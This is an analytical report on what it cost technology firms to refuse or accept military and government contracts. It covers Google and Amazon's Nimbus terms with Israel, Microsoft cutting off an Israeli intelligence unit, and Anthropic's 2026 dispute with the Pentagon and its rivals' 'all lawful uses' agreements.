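Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus is for ministries "who agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, gave staff a similar assurance in October 2024. The published overview contradicts part of this, since it says that only the adjusted terms apply to the cloud services.

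Israel could have agreed to Google's acceptable use policy without accepting any real limit on surveillance. Google's second internal report treated the policy as a rule against things like computer viruses and illegal images, and described a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break it. The report added that where Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading most favourable to the customer would apply.

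Google also says that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But according to one of the two reports, Google's internal documents indicate that Nimbus would cover unclassified work for the defence ministry and for Shin Bet, the domestic security service, while a separate contract code-named "Natrolite" would cover classified work. Unclassified work for an army can still include much that Google's employees object to.

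Amazon said in October 2025 that it does not discuss customer relationships without consent or "have visibility into their workloads". Israel's finance ministry said that Amazon and Google have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests" and that the agreements are confidential. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. None of the three directly addressed the reported ban on restricting Israel's access. The ministry's answer is more consistent with the leaked documents than Google's is.

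### Did Israel learn from earlier protests?

Israeli officials had protests in mind. When they announced the contract in May 2021, they said it would keep the service running even if the companies came under pressure to boycott the country, according to Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*. The leaked documents show that officials worried specifically about employees or shareholders persuading the companies to restrict access. In one document, officials imagined the companies deciding "that a certain customer is causing them damage" and ending their sales to it.

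Israel clearly planned for employee pressure in general, and it is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that Google's exit from Project Maven in 2018 was one of the reasons. Google was one of the bidders, and its exit was an obvious example of what the officials feared. But none of the published passages mentions Maven, and campaigners had been calling for boycotts of Israel for many years before it. The letter that more than 250 Google employees signed in May 2021 to protest against the Israeli military cannot have prompted the terms, because du Boulay had described the contract as non-negotiable five months earlier.

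If the guess is right, Google's refusal over Maven gave a different government a reason to ask every bidder for a contract that ruled out such a refusal, and Google itself then signed. A study of Google's competitors would miss this effect, because it came through a customer's demands and not through Amazon being persuaded to accept looser terms. The Pentagon's January 2026 order to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts similarly leaves the customer's own law as the main limit, although no public evidence suggests that the Pentagon copied Nimbus.

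### Microsoft's losing bid

According to The Wire, Google and Amazon's willingness to accept Israel's conditions was "reportedly part of the reason" they beat Microsoft. If so, Microsoft refused certain terms at the bidding stage, and its rivals set the minimum standard by accepting them.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one joint investigation, published more than four years after the tender, and The Wire's article neither names a source for the claim nor identifies the conditions Microsoft rejected. Oracle and IBM also lost, with no report that they objected to anything, so a bidder could evidently lose for other reasons. Microsoft challenged the result in court before withdrawing its appeal, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. It plainly still wanted the contract, though it may have hoped to win without accepting every term.

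Even if the report is accurate, Microsoft's objection does not fully count as a costly refusal. Microsoft announced no principle at the time, and it could have objected for legal reasons, since a promise to reveal secret court orders would worry any American company's lawyers. The objection was also confidential, so it could not set an example for competitors who did not hear of it.

The tender's design made a refusal unlikely to succeed. Israel needed two suppliers and had at least five bidders, so at least four would have had to reject the terms to leave it short. Each refusal would also have improved the remaining bidders' chances. If five equally strong bidders compete for two places, each has a 40% chance of winning. That chance rises to 50% if one drops out and 67% if two do.

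### Microsoft cuts off Unit 8200

Microsoft kept its separate business with Israel's military. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store a vast collection of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Globes gave the Israeli argument that the system let the army monitor conversations about planned attacks.

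On 15 August Microsoft opened a formal review under the law firm Covington & Burling and pointed out that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. The investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open the Israeli defence ministry's files because Microsoft also promises its customers privacy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions and their associated cloud storage and AI services.

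The decision affected a small part of the relationship. Smith said it would not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* quotes Hossam Nasr, who helped organise the protests at Microsoft and was dismissed over them, calling the decision an "unprecedented" win but saying that it covered "only one unit in the Israeli military". Microsoft's final report in June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation.

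The Nimbus terms reportedly forbid a partial refusal of this kind. Microsoft could make one because the ministry was a standard commercial customer, bound by the same usage rules as other customers. Microsoft had also kept some discretion over special requests. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it approved some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help with rescuing hostages and denied others.

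### Where the recordings went

The Guardian's article gave Unit 8200 seven weeks' warning before Smith's announcement. According to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*, the unit moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the article and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services. The claim about Amazon rests on anonymous accounts, including those that intelligence sources gave The Guardian. In its final report, Microsoft cites the press and says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing platform. Amazon has not confirmed that it received the recordings.

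If these accounts are correct, the cut-off came too late to separate the unit from its archive, which it had already moved because of publicity and the prospect of a refusal. The cut-off could still have deprived the unit of AI tools it was using. Amazon would not have needed to loosen its terms to take the recordings, because it had agreed to the Nimbus terms in 2021. Israel already had two other cloud suppliers under contract, which must have made switching much easier than for a customer starting a new tender.

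The switch may have caused problems. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the October 7 attack. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings in the case against him. If the restrictions are responsible, then besides hampering surveillance they have hampered a criminal trial, which Microsoft presumably did not intend.

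### What the refusal cost Microsoft

The cut-off counts as a refusal because Microsoft stated a principle and gave up sales it could have kept making to a customer that still wanted the service. Microsoft has not published the value of the disabled subscriptions, but a single unit's storage and AI bill is unlikely to matter to a company of its size. The larger risk was to its other business with the Israeli state.

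Microsoft's position in Israel shows signs of damage. In August 2026 the company chose Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli operation for a decade, to lead its own. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) described the role as likely to be challenging. גלעד (2026), in *מאחורי המעבר המסקרן בתעשיית המחשוב הישראלית*, a commentary in the newspaper's Hebrew edition, wrote that the company was fighting to keep its hold in the government and the defence establishment. Neither article puts a figure on lost business, and Microsoft's position had already suffered when it lost the Nimbus tender.

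Critics on the other side were also dissatisfied. On 7 May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. Soon afterwards, news broke that Microsoft had fired its previous Israel manager. EFF suspected that the firing was connected to the investigation, but complained that outsiders had to infer this. The Decoder noted that the final report left out the staff departures in Israel, so it did not settle whether there was a connection.

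Microsoft did announce changes to its procedures in the report. It is strengthening its human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and it will review its usage policies periodically. It is also examining how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States, giving staff more guidance, and letting them report concerns anonymously. Stricter checks could lead Microsoft to refuse more work before signing, when refusing costs it least and is least visible. Microsoft also promises customers more "predictability", which is fair to them but would help a customer that wants to move its data before Microsoft acts.

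### Amazon and Google since the cut-off

Neither rival has announced a stricter rule or a change to Nimbus since September 2025. When reporters asked Google about the leaked terms a month later, its spokesperson said, "Nothing has changed". EFF accuses both companies of "continually choosing to look the other way".

In November 2026, the Guardian reported from another leak that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition. The upload was in early 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, so Amazon cannot have been taking work that Microsoft had turned down. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* adds that the documents do not show whether the software determined any particular arrest.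 Amazon has withheld the tool, Rekognition, from American police for most criminal investigations since 2020, but that restriction evidently did not stop a foreign army from using it.

Microsoft's review found enough evidence to act on in the company's own billing records and messages, without looking at its customer's files. Amazon presumably has similar records, which suggests that its repeated statement that it cannot see its customers' workloads is a weaker excuse than it sounds.

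Amazon's options for acting on such evidence are less clear. If the leaked terms are accurate, cutting off the army unit would expose Amazon to a lawsuit in Israel and heavy penalties. But the contract may not be the main reason Amazon has not acted. Google dismissed about 50 people after the 2024 protests against Nimbus, and neither company has publicly asked Israel to renegotiate. A company that is content with a contract behaves much like one that cannot leave it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the countermeasures have changed Google's and Amazon's behaviour.

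## What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, most of the penalty came from outside the contract. The government used its powers over national security purchasing, which also threatened the company's business with other customers. Google and Amazon, by contrast, knew the penalties for refusing Israel before they signed the Nimbus contract, because Israel had written them into it.

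The penalty for refusing is what a firm loses overall by saying no:

penalty = lost sale + punishment beyond the sale − offsetting gains

The lost sale is the profit the firm would have made from the contract. Punishment beyond the sale is anything the buyer does to the firm, such as warning off other customers, besides taking its own business elsewhere. Offsetting gains are the customers, staff and investors the refusal attracts or keeps.

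Rivals deciding whether to refuse can look at the first firm's net gain or loss, but their own may differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first firm to refuse loses a $100 million sale and another $500 million to punishment, but gains $700 million from customers who admire it for refusing. It ends up $100 million better off. A second firm might face the same losses but gain only $200 million, because many of those customers have already moved to the first firm. It would end up $400 million worse off.

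### From the contract to the deadline

Anthropic had worked with the American military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Claude became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System.

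Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon was already tense by December. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop hypersonic missiles headed for the United States. The answer outraged Michael, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The same month, the military used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

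Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported in mid-February that the Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating for months. Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms, but it wanted to keep barring mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement.

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5.01 p.m. on Friday to agree. The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from covered contracts as a danger to national security systems. It also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. Amodei refused on Thursday. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude endangered national security and the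 other that Claude was essential to it.

On Friday President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement that night. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March and sued on 9 March.

### Seven months to remove Claude

The government allowed about six months to phase out Claude. War with Iran began the day after the deadline, and the military reportedly kept using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data, according to Fortune (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to supply the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required.

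The Pentagon announced in June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune 2026). In September Michael put the figure at about 90% and said the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that officials had confirmed that all use had ended. Several sources told the BBC that Claude was still helping with operations against Iran at the start of October, more than a month after the deadline. A former defence official said that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳 2026) summarises the BBC's account.

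### Anthropic's reasons for the two red lines

A red line is a use that a firm says it will not permit at any price. Anthropic gave different reasons for each of its two red lines.

Amodei argued that the law on domestic surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record reveals little, and people could never have pieced together millions of them by hand, but AI can combine them automatically into a picture of anyone's life. An "all lawful purposes" clause would therefore have allowed some of the surveillance that worried Anthropic most.

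Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he thought they would be unreliable. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he thought current models made too many mistakes to power them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and said that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic could drop this red line without contradicting itself once the models improved and proper oversight existed, but its objection to mass surveillance would remain.

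### The Pentagon's case

Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, and that people had to trust their armed forces to some degree, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires human judgment over the use of force and senior review of new systems, but it does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. The department can also legally buy Americans' data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* also argued that nobody could expect this administration to follow the law carefully. And if the Pentagon never intended either use, Anthropic's exceptions would hardly have restricted the department.

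The Pentagon had a better argument about who should decide. Officials complained that the exceptions left many grey areas. For example, somebody would have to judge whether searching a large set of American phone records for one terrorist cell counted as mass surveillance. An army has good reason not to want to discuss that with a supplier during an operation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) raised the same question of democratic control that Brad Smith had raised in 2018. It also noted that the investor Vinod Khosla admired Anthropic for having principles but disagreed with this one.

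Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and that, to its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected a single mission. This answers the charge that it was interfering in operations, but it doesn't resolve the grey areas, because someone still has to decide which operations fall within the broad categories the exceptions cover.

The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic. Several lawyers not involved in the case told The Information that the department could have cut ties without the designation, which they said was meant for sabotage and spying by foreign companies. Anthropic was offering to keep the tool running until the Pentagon had replaced it, and the Pentagon went on using it for seven months. These facts weaken the possible defense that a supplier able to withhold an important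 tool in wartime is a risk wherever it is based.

### Critics who wanted more

Anthropic's refusal gave people who oppose military AI little of what they wanted. The company supported every lawful national security use outside its two exceptions. The surveillance exception protects only Americans, and the weapons exception allows Claude to help pick targets as long as a person makes the final decision.

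In a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been involved, but that such a use would not have violated its red lines. Those red lines would also have allowed Project Maven, the contract that Google gave up after its employees protested in 2018. Even if every rival had copied Anthropic, the industry's minimum standards would have become stricter for only two uses.

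Anthropic had also conceded a lot to the Pentagon before it refused. Its published usage policy rules out far more than two military uses, but by late February it was offering the Pentagon every lawful use except the two it refused.

Anthropic loosened another commitment in the same week. On 24 February, the day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing potentially dangerous models. The new version dropped the company's commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

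Kaplan's reason is a form of the replacement argument, which Anthropic was declining to act on in its dispute with the Pentagon. The two positions are compatible, because a company can think that pausing alone would achieve nothing and still refuse to take part in surveillance. The Pentagon is not known to have demanded the change, so it does not look like an attempt to win favour. But it suggests that Anthropic will give up a commitment when keeping it seems too great a competitive disadvantage. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's share-offering document, that Anthropic would not slow AI development unilaterally.

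Other critics suspected that Anthropic's principles served its business. A summary in Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, a collection of articles from a technology newsletter, describes Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety as a licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. The refusal did bring good publicity, but a company looking for publicity could have found a much safer opponent, and Anthropic refused after the Pentagon had told it what the punishment might be. Amodei also pointed to several hundred million dollars of revenue that Anthropic had given up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is a weaker sign of independence, since Washington approved of the decision.

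### The lost sale

The Pentagon cancelled an agreement worth up to $200 million. It might have spent less than that, and Anthropic would have had to pay for computing power out of whatever it received.

The contract soon became small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* put annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026. The full $200 million was about 5% of a year's revenue when Anthropic won the contract and about 2% shortly before it refused. By October 2026, when Sacra's *Anthropic* estimated annualised revenue at $80 billion, it was 0.25%.

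Anthropic's position inside the Pentagon was probably worth more than the contract. Claude was the only leading model cleared for the department's classified systems until xAI won approval in the week of the deadline. A modest start there can grow into a central role, as Palantir's did with Maven. In March, insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting designation would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years.

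That estimate is hard to check, and it combines lost Pentagon sales with lost sales to other companies. The same insiders thought Claude was far better for warfare than its competitors, which might need months to come close. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model. He had an obvious interest in praising the replacement, but he also said it had been a mistake to depend on any single model. Even if Anthropic had signed, it would probably soon have had to share the work with its competitors.

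### Punishment beyond the sale

Hegseth's announcement on 27 February went much further than ending a contract. He declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the military and had invested billions in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. They also sell Anthropic computing power or chips. If the government had enforced the ban literally, Anthropic might not have survived.

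The formal designation was much narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so a missile maker could still use Claude for its civilian products. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the original version would have been "corporate murder" but the official one would not be too disruptive.

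Anthropic lost customers because it refused the Pentagon. Contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work, according to RTÉ. J2 Ventures, a fund that invests in defence start-ups, said that ten of its companies were replacing Claude in their defence work (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September (TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, 2026). Microsoft, which had built Claude into services for the Pentagon, complained to the court about urgent compliance costs (S&P Global). A cautious contractor might drop Claude altogether rather than have to prove that its civilian and military work never mixed.

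In court declarations on 9 March, three Anthropic executives said the blacklisting could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, Babu and Thomas reported for Reuters. At a later hearing, Anthropic's lawyer gave the finance chief's range as hundreds of millions to billions. He asked the government to promise not to retaliate further before the next hearing, and the government's lawyer declined, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Customers therefore had to consider the risk of further retaliation as well as the blacklisting itself.

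The loss estimates in the declarations are probably high, because Anthropic had to convince a judge that it was suffering serious harm. They were also forecasts, made when nobody knew how widely the government would apply the ban. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A loss of $3 billion, which is in the upper part of the range, would equal about 9% of that.

Anthropic repeated the warning to investors that autumn in the prospectus for its planned share sale. It said the president's order and the designation might cause "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies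 list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over an omission, so the warning is weak evidence that customers left.

Other setbacks are harder to blame on the refusal. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had little need for the money, since it had raised $30 billion in February, and it raised another $65 billion in May. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. The restrictions were not necessarily part of the same punishment, although Anthropic listed them beside the Pentagon dispute in the prospectus.

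The Trump administration had disliked Anthropic before the dispute. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of fear-mongering to get regulation that would suit it. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the clash was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". A company on better terms with the White House might have received a milder punishment for the same refusal.

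Rivals also had reason to underestimate how long the punishment would last. *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, reported soon after the designation that bettors gave it only a 28% chance of surviving in court. An appeals court upheld it in September, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### New customers and faster growth

The public reacted immediately, and on 28 February Claude overtook ChatGPT, which some users were boycotting over OpenAI's deal, as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic said that it was breaking its sign-up record every day and that its number of paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

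The subscriber figure covers two months, but the dispute drew wide attention only in the second half of February. Anthropic had also run advertisements around the Super Bowl early that month, promising to keep Claude free of adverts. Nobody outside the company can tell how many people subscribed because of the dispute, or how many of them stayed.

Anthropic would not have needed very many extra subscribers to make up for the lost contract. Claude's basic paid plan costs $20 a month, so a million extra subscribers who stayed from March to December would pay $200 million, the most the Pentagon's agreement could have been worth.

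Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time. Axios did not connect this with the refusal. A firm choosing a model to write its software presumably cares more about code quality than about Pentagon contracts, although some managers may have seen the refusal as a sign that Anthropic would also keep its promises to them.

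The revenue figures Sacra collected show whether growth changed after the refusal. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full-year total minus revenue for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
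| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Revenue was already more than doubling in the first quarter, and two thirds of that quarter had passed before the designation. Growth was slightly faster in the second quarter and much slower in the third. The refusal cannot have done overwhelming harm, but the figures do not show that it helped. About 79% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay by usage, and one programmer running AI agents all day can use more than many people chatting. Mowshowitz blamed the third-quarter slowdown mainly on stronger competition and complaints about Anthropic's models.

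Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion on 12 February to $965 billion on 28 May. Investors evidently did not expect the designation to cripple the company. But they were paying for its revenue growth, so the valuation is not separate evidence that the refusal was good for business.

The effect on recruiting may be important, but no public figures isolate it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they feared that commercial pressure was diverting it from its mission, and Fortune (2026) suggested that principles might motivate Anthropic's staff unusually strongly. Some employees might have resigned if Amodei had signed. Keeping them would be a gain from refusing, even if the refusal attracted no new hires.

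Anthropic's rivals had to decide before most of the consequences of its refusal were known. OpenAI announced its agreement on the night of the designation, when Hegseth was threatening to cut Anthropic off from much of American industry and Claude had not yet topped the app chart. Google signed two months later. By then the formal punishment had turned out to be narrower than Hegseth's threat, but Anthropic's best quarter had barely begun.

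Some of Anthropic's gains also depended on what its rivals did. People who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in protest were reacting to the difference between the two companies, and would have had no reason to switch if OpenAI had refused as well. But the Pentagon would also have found it harder to punish both companies while it still needed a replacement for Claude.

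## What Anthropic's rivals signed

By the end of April 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI models on classified networks for any lawful use. Anthropic was losing its place on those networks because it had refused to do the same. The Pentagon ended up with several suppliers on looser terms than its previous supplier had accepted, though this alone doesn't show that the refusal backfired.

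That is right only if the rivals accepted terms they would have turned down if Anthropic had signed. It is fairly well known when they accepted the clause, but much less is known about the conditions each got in return, because most of the contract text is still secret.

### Policies and contracts before 2026

OpenAI and Google relaxed their published rules on military work well before Anthropic's refusal, so the refusal cannot explain those changes. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted the ban without announcing it. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge it had made after Project Maven, according to Nolan. Anthropic was moving in the same direction, and started working with the American military in June 2024.

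In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The papers The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit run to more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on their newest models, receive briefings on military operations in return, and take part in simulated crises.

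Much of the wording in the four contracts was identical, which shows how similar the companies' starting positions were. All four included a passage about refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this passage undercut the companies' later talk of firm red lines. But "autonomous systems" could include a drone that delivers supplies, so the passage does not by itself contradict a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

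Claude was the only leading model on the classified networks, and Anthropic's terms, unlike the others', excluded its use there for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to Hegseth about the contracts in July, says the Pentagon had previously agreed to these limits. So in practice the Pentagon could use a leading model for classified work only on Anthropic's terms.

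### The order of events

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military uses |
| February 2025 | Google drops its weapons pledge |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have similar Pentagon contracts |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days |
| 12 January | Hegseth says that xAI's model, Grok, will run on Pentagon networks, including classified ones |
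| By 9 February | Google and xAI, then OpenAI, accept "all lawful uses" on an unclassified platform |
| 15 February | Axios reports that the Pentagon may cut off Anthropic |
| 23 February | An official confirms xAI's deal for classified networks |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation of Anthropic; OpenAI signs |
| 2 March | OpenAI announces tighter wording on surveillance |
| 27 April | Google signs |
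| 1 May | The Pentagon announces classified agreements with eight companies |

Hegseth's memorandum applied to every AI supplier, and its deadline fell on 8 July. In it, he told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as its developers intend. He publicised the strategy on 12 January, the same day he promised to bring Grok onto the Pentagon's networks, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*.

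The other companies first accepted the clause for GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. Albergotti reported on 11 February that Google and xAI had already agreed to it and removed some of the restrictions built into their models. OpenAI agreed after months of discussion about how its employees would react. It supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, which could still refuse some requests.

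Four days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported instead that all three companies had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, is compatible with either account. It mentions safeguards in the models and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses".

Accepting the clause for GenAI.mil was a fairly small concession. A source told Axios that people would use the chatbots to make PowerPoint slides, not to develop autonomous weapons. The clause matters much more on classified networks, where the military plans missions and selects targets.

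xAI accepted it there too. By 19 February it had told the Pentagon that it was fine with all lawful use "at any classification level", according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). News of the signed deal came on 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline.

### Did the refusal lower the floor?

When the Pentagon announced on 27 February that it was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, it already had a standing order, in a memorandum of 9 January, to demand the clause from every supplier. xAI had also already accepted the clause for classified work, in a deal reported on 23 February. Seeing Anthropic punished therefore cannot have led xAI to lower its terms. xAI may have hurried to sign after reading that Anthropic was in trouble, but Hegseth had announced Grok's arrival on classified networks a month before those reports.

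Anthropic was resisting before it was punished, though. By mid-February it had been negotiating with the Pentagon for months, so it may already have been refusing in private when Hegseth wrote the memorandum. If he ordered the clause partly because of Anthropic, the refusal affected every rival through his order. Nobody has published evidence of this, and Tillipman describes the opposite sequence, in which the memorandum brought Anthropic's existing arrangements into conflict with the Pentagon's new policy. The Department of War memorandum also suggests a broader motive, because the order appears under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism" about AI, in the same paragraph as a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'".

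If Anthropic had said yes, Claude would have been available on classified networks for all lawful purposes, as the Pentagon was demanding. Either way, the Pentagon would have had a supplier on those terms by the end of February.

This holds even if xAI was not a capable supplier. An official admitted to Axios that Anthropic's competitors were "just behind" in specialised government applications, and it was unclear whether Grok could replace Claude. If Grok does not count, the floor for classified work stayed at Anthropic's terms until OpenAI signed on 27 February. But it would have fallen to the same level that day if Anthropic had signed instead. The floor fell because the Pentagon insisted on the clause and at least one capable company would accept it.

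The refusal could still have affected how quickly the others signed and which conditions they obtained. It probably hurried OpenAI. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), the Pentagon had gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but a source said on 23 February that the two were not close to a deal. They reached one four days later. OpenAI has said it stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

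### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published parts of its contract on 28 February, together with three red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two red lines closely resemble Anthropic's.

The published wording of OpenAI's contract prohibits less than its red lines do. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Suppose the Pentagon approves a drone that can attack radar stations without a human's permission, and its policy does not require human control in that case. OpenAI's red line would forbid running the drone on its models, but the published clause would not.

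OpenAI relies on technical arrangements to close this gap. It supplies the models only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the software on board. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) noted that cloud networks can run automated decision systems too, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, including software that checks how people use the models. Its employees with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon's staff.

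Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection OpenAI has. A filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a legal dispute comes afterwards. But she also points out that the published text does not settle who prevails if OpenAI's filters block something lawful. The Pentagon can cite the "all lawful purposes" clause, and OpenAI can cite its discretion over the filters.

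OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sound certain of winning such an argument. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

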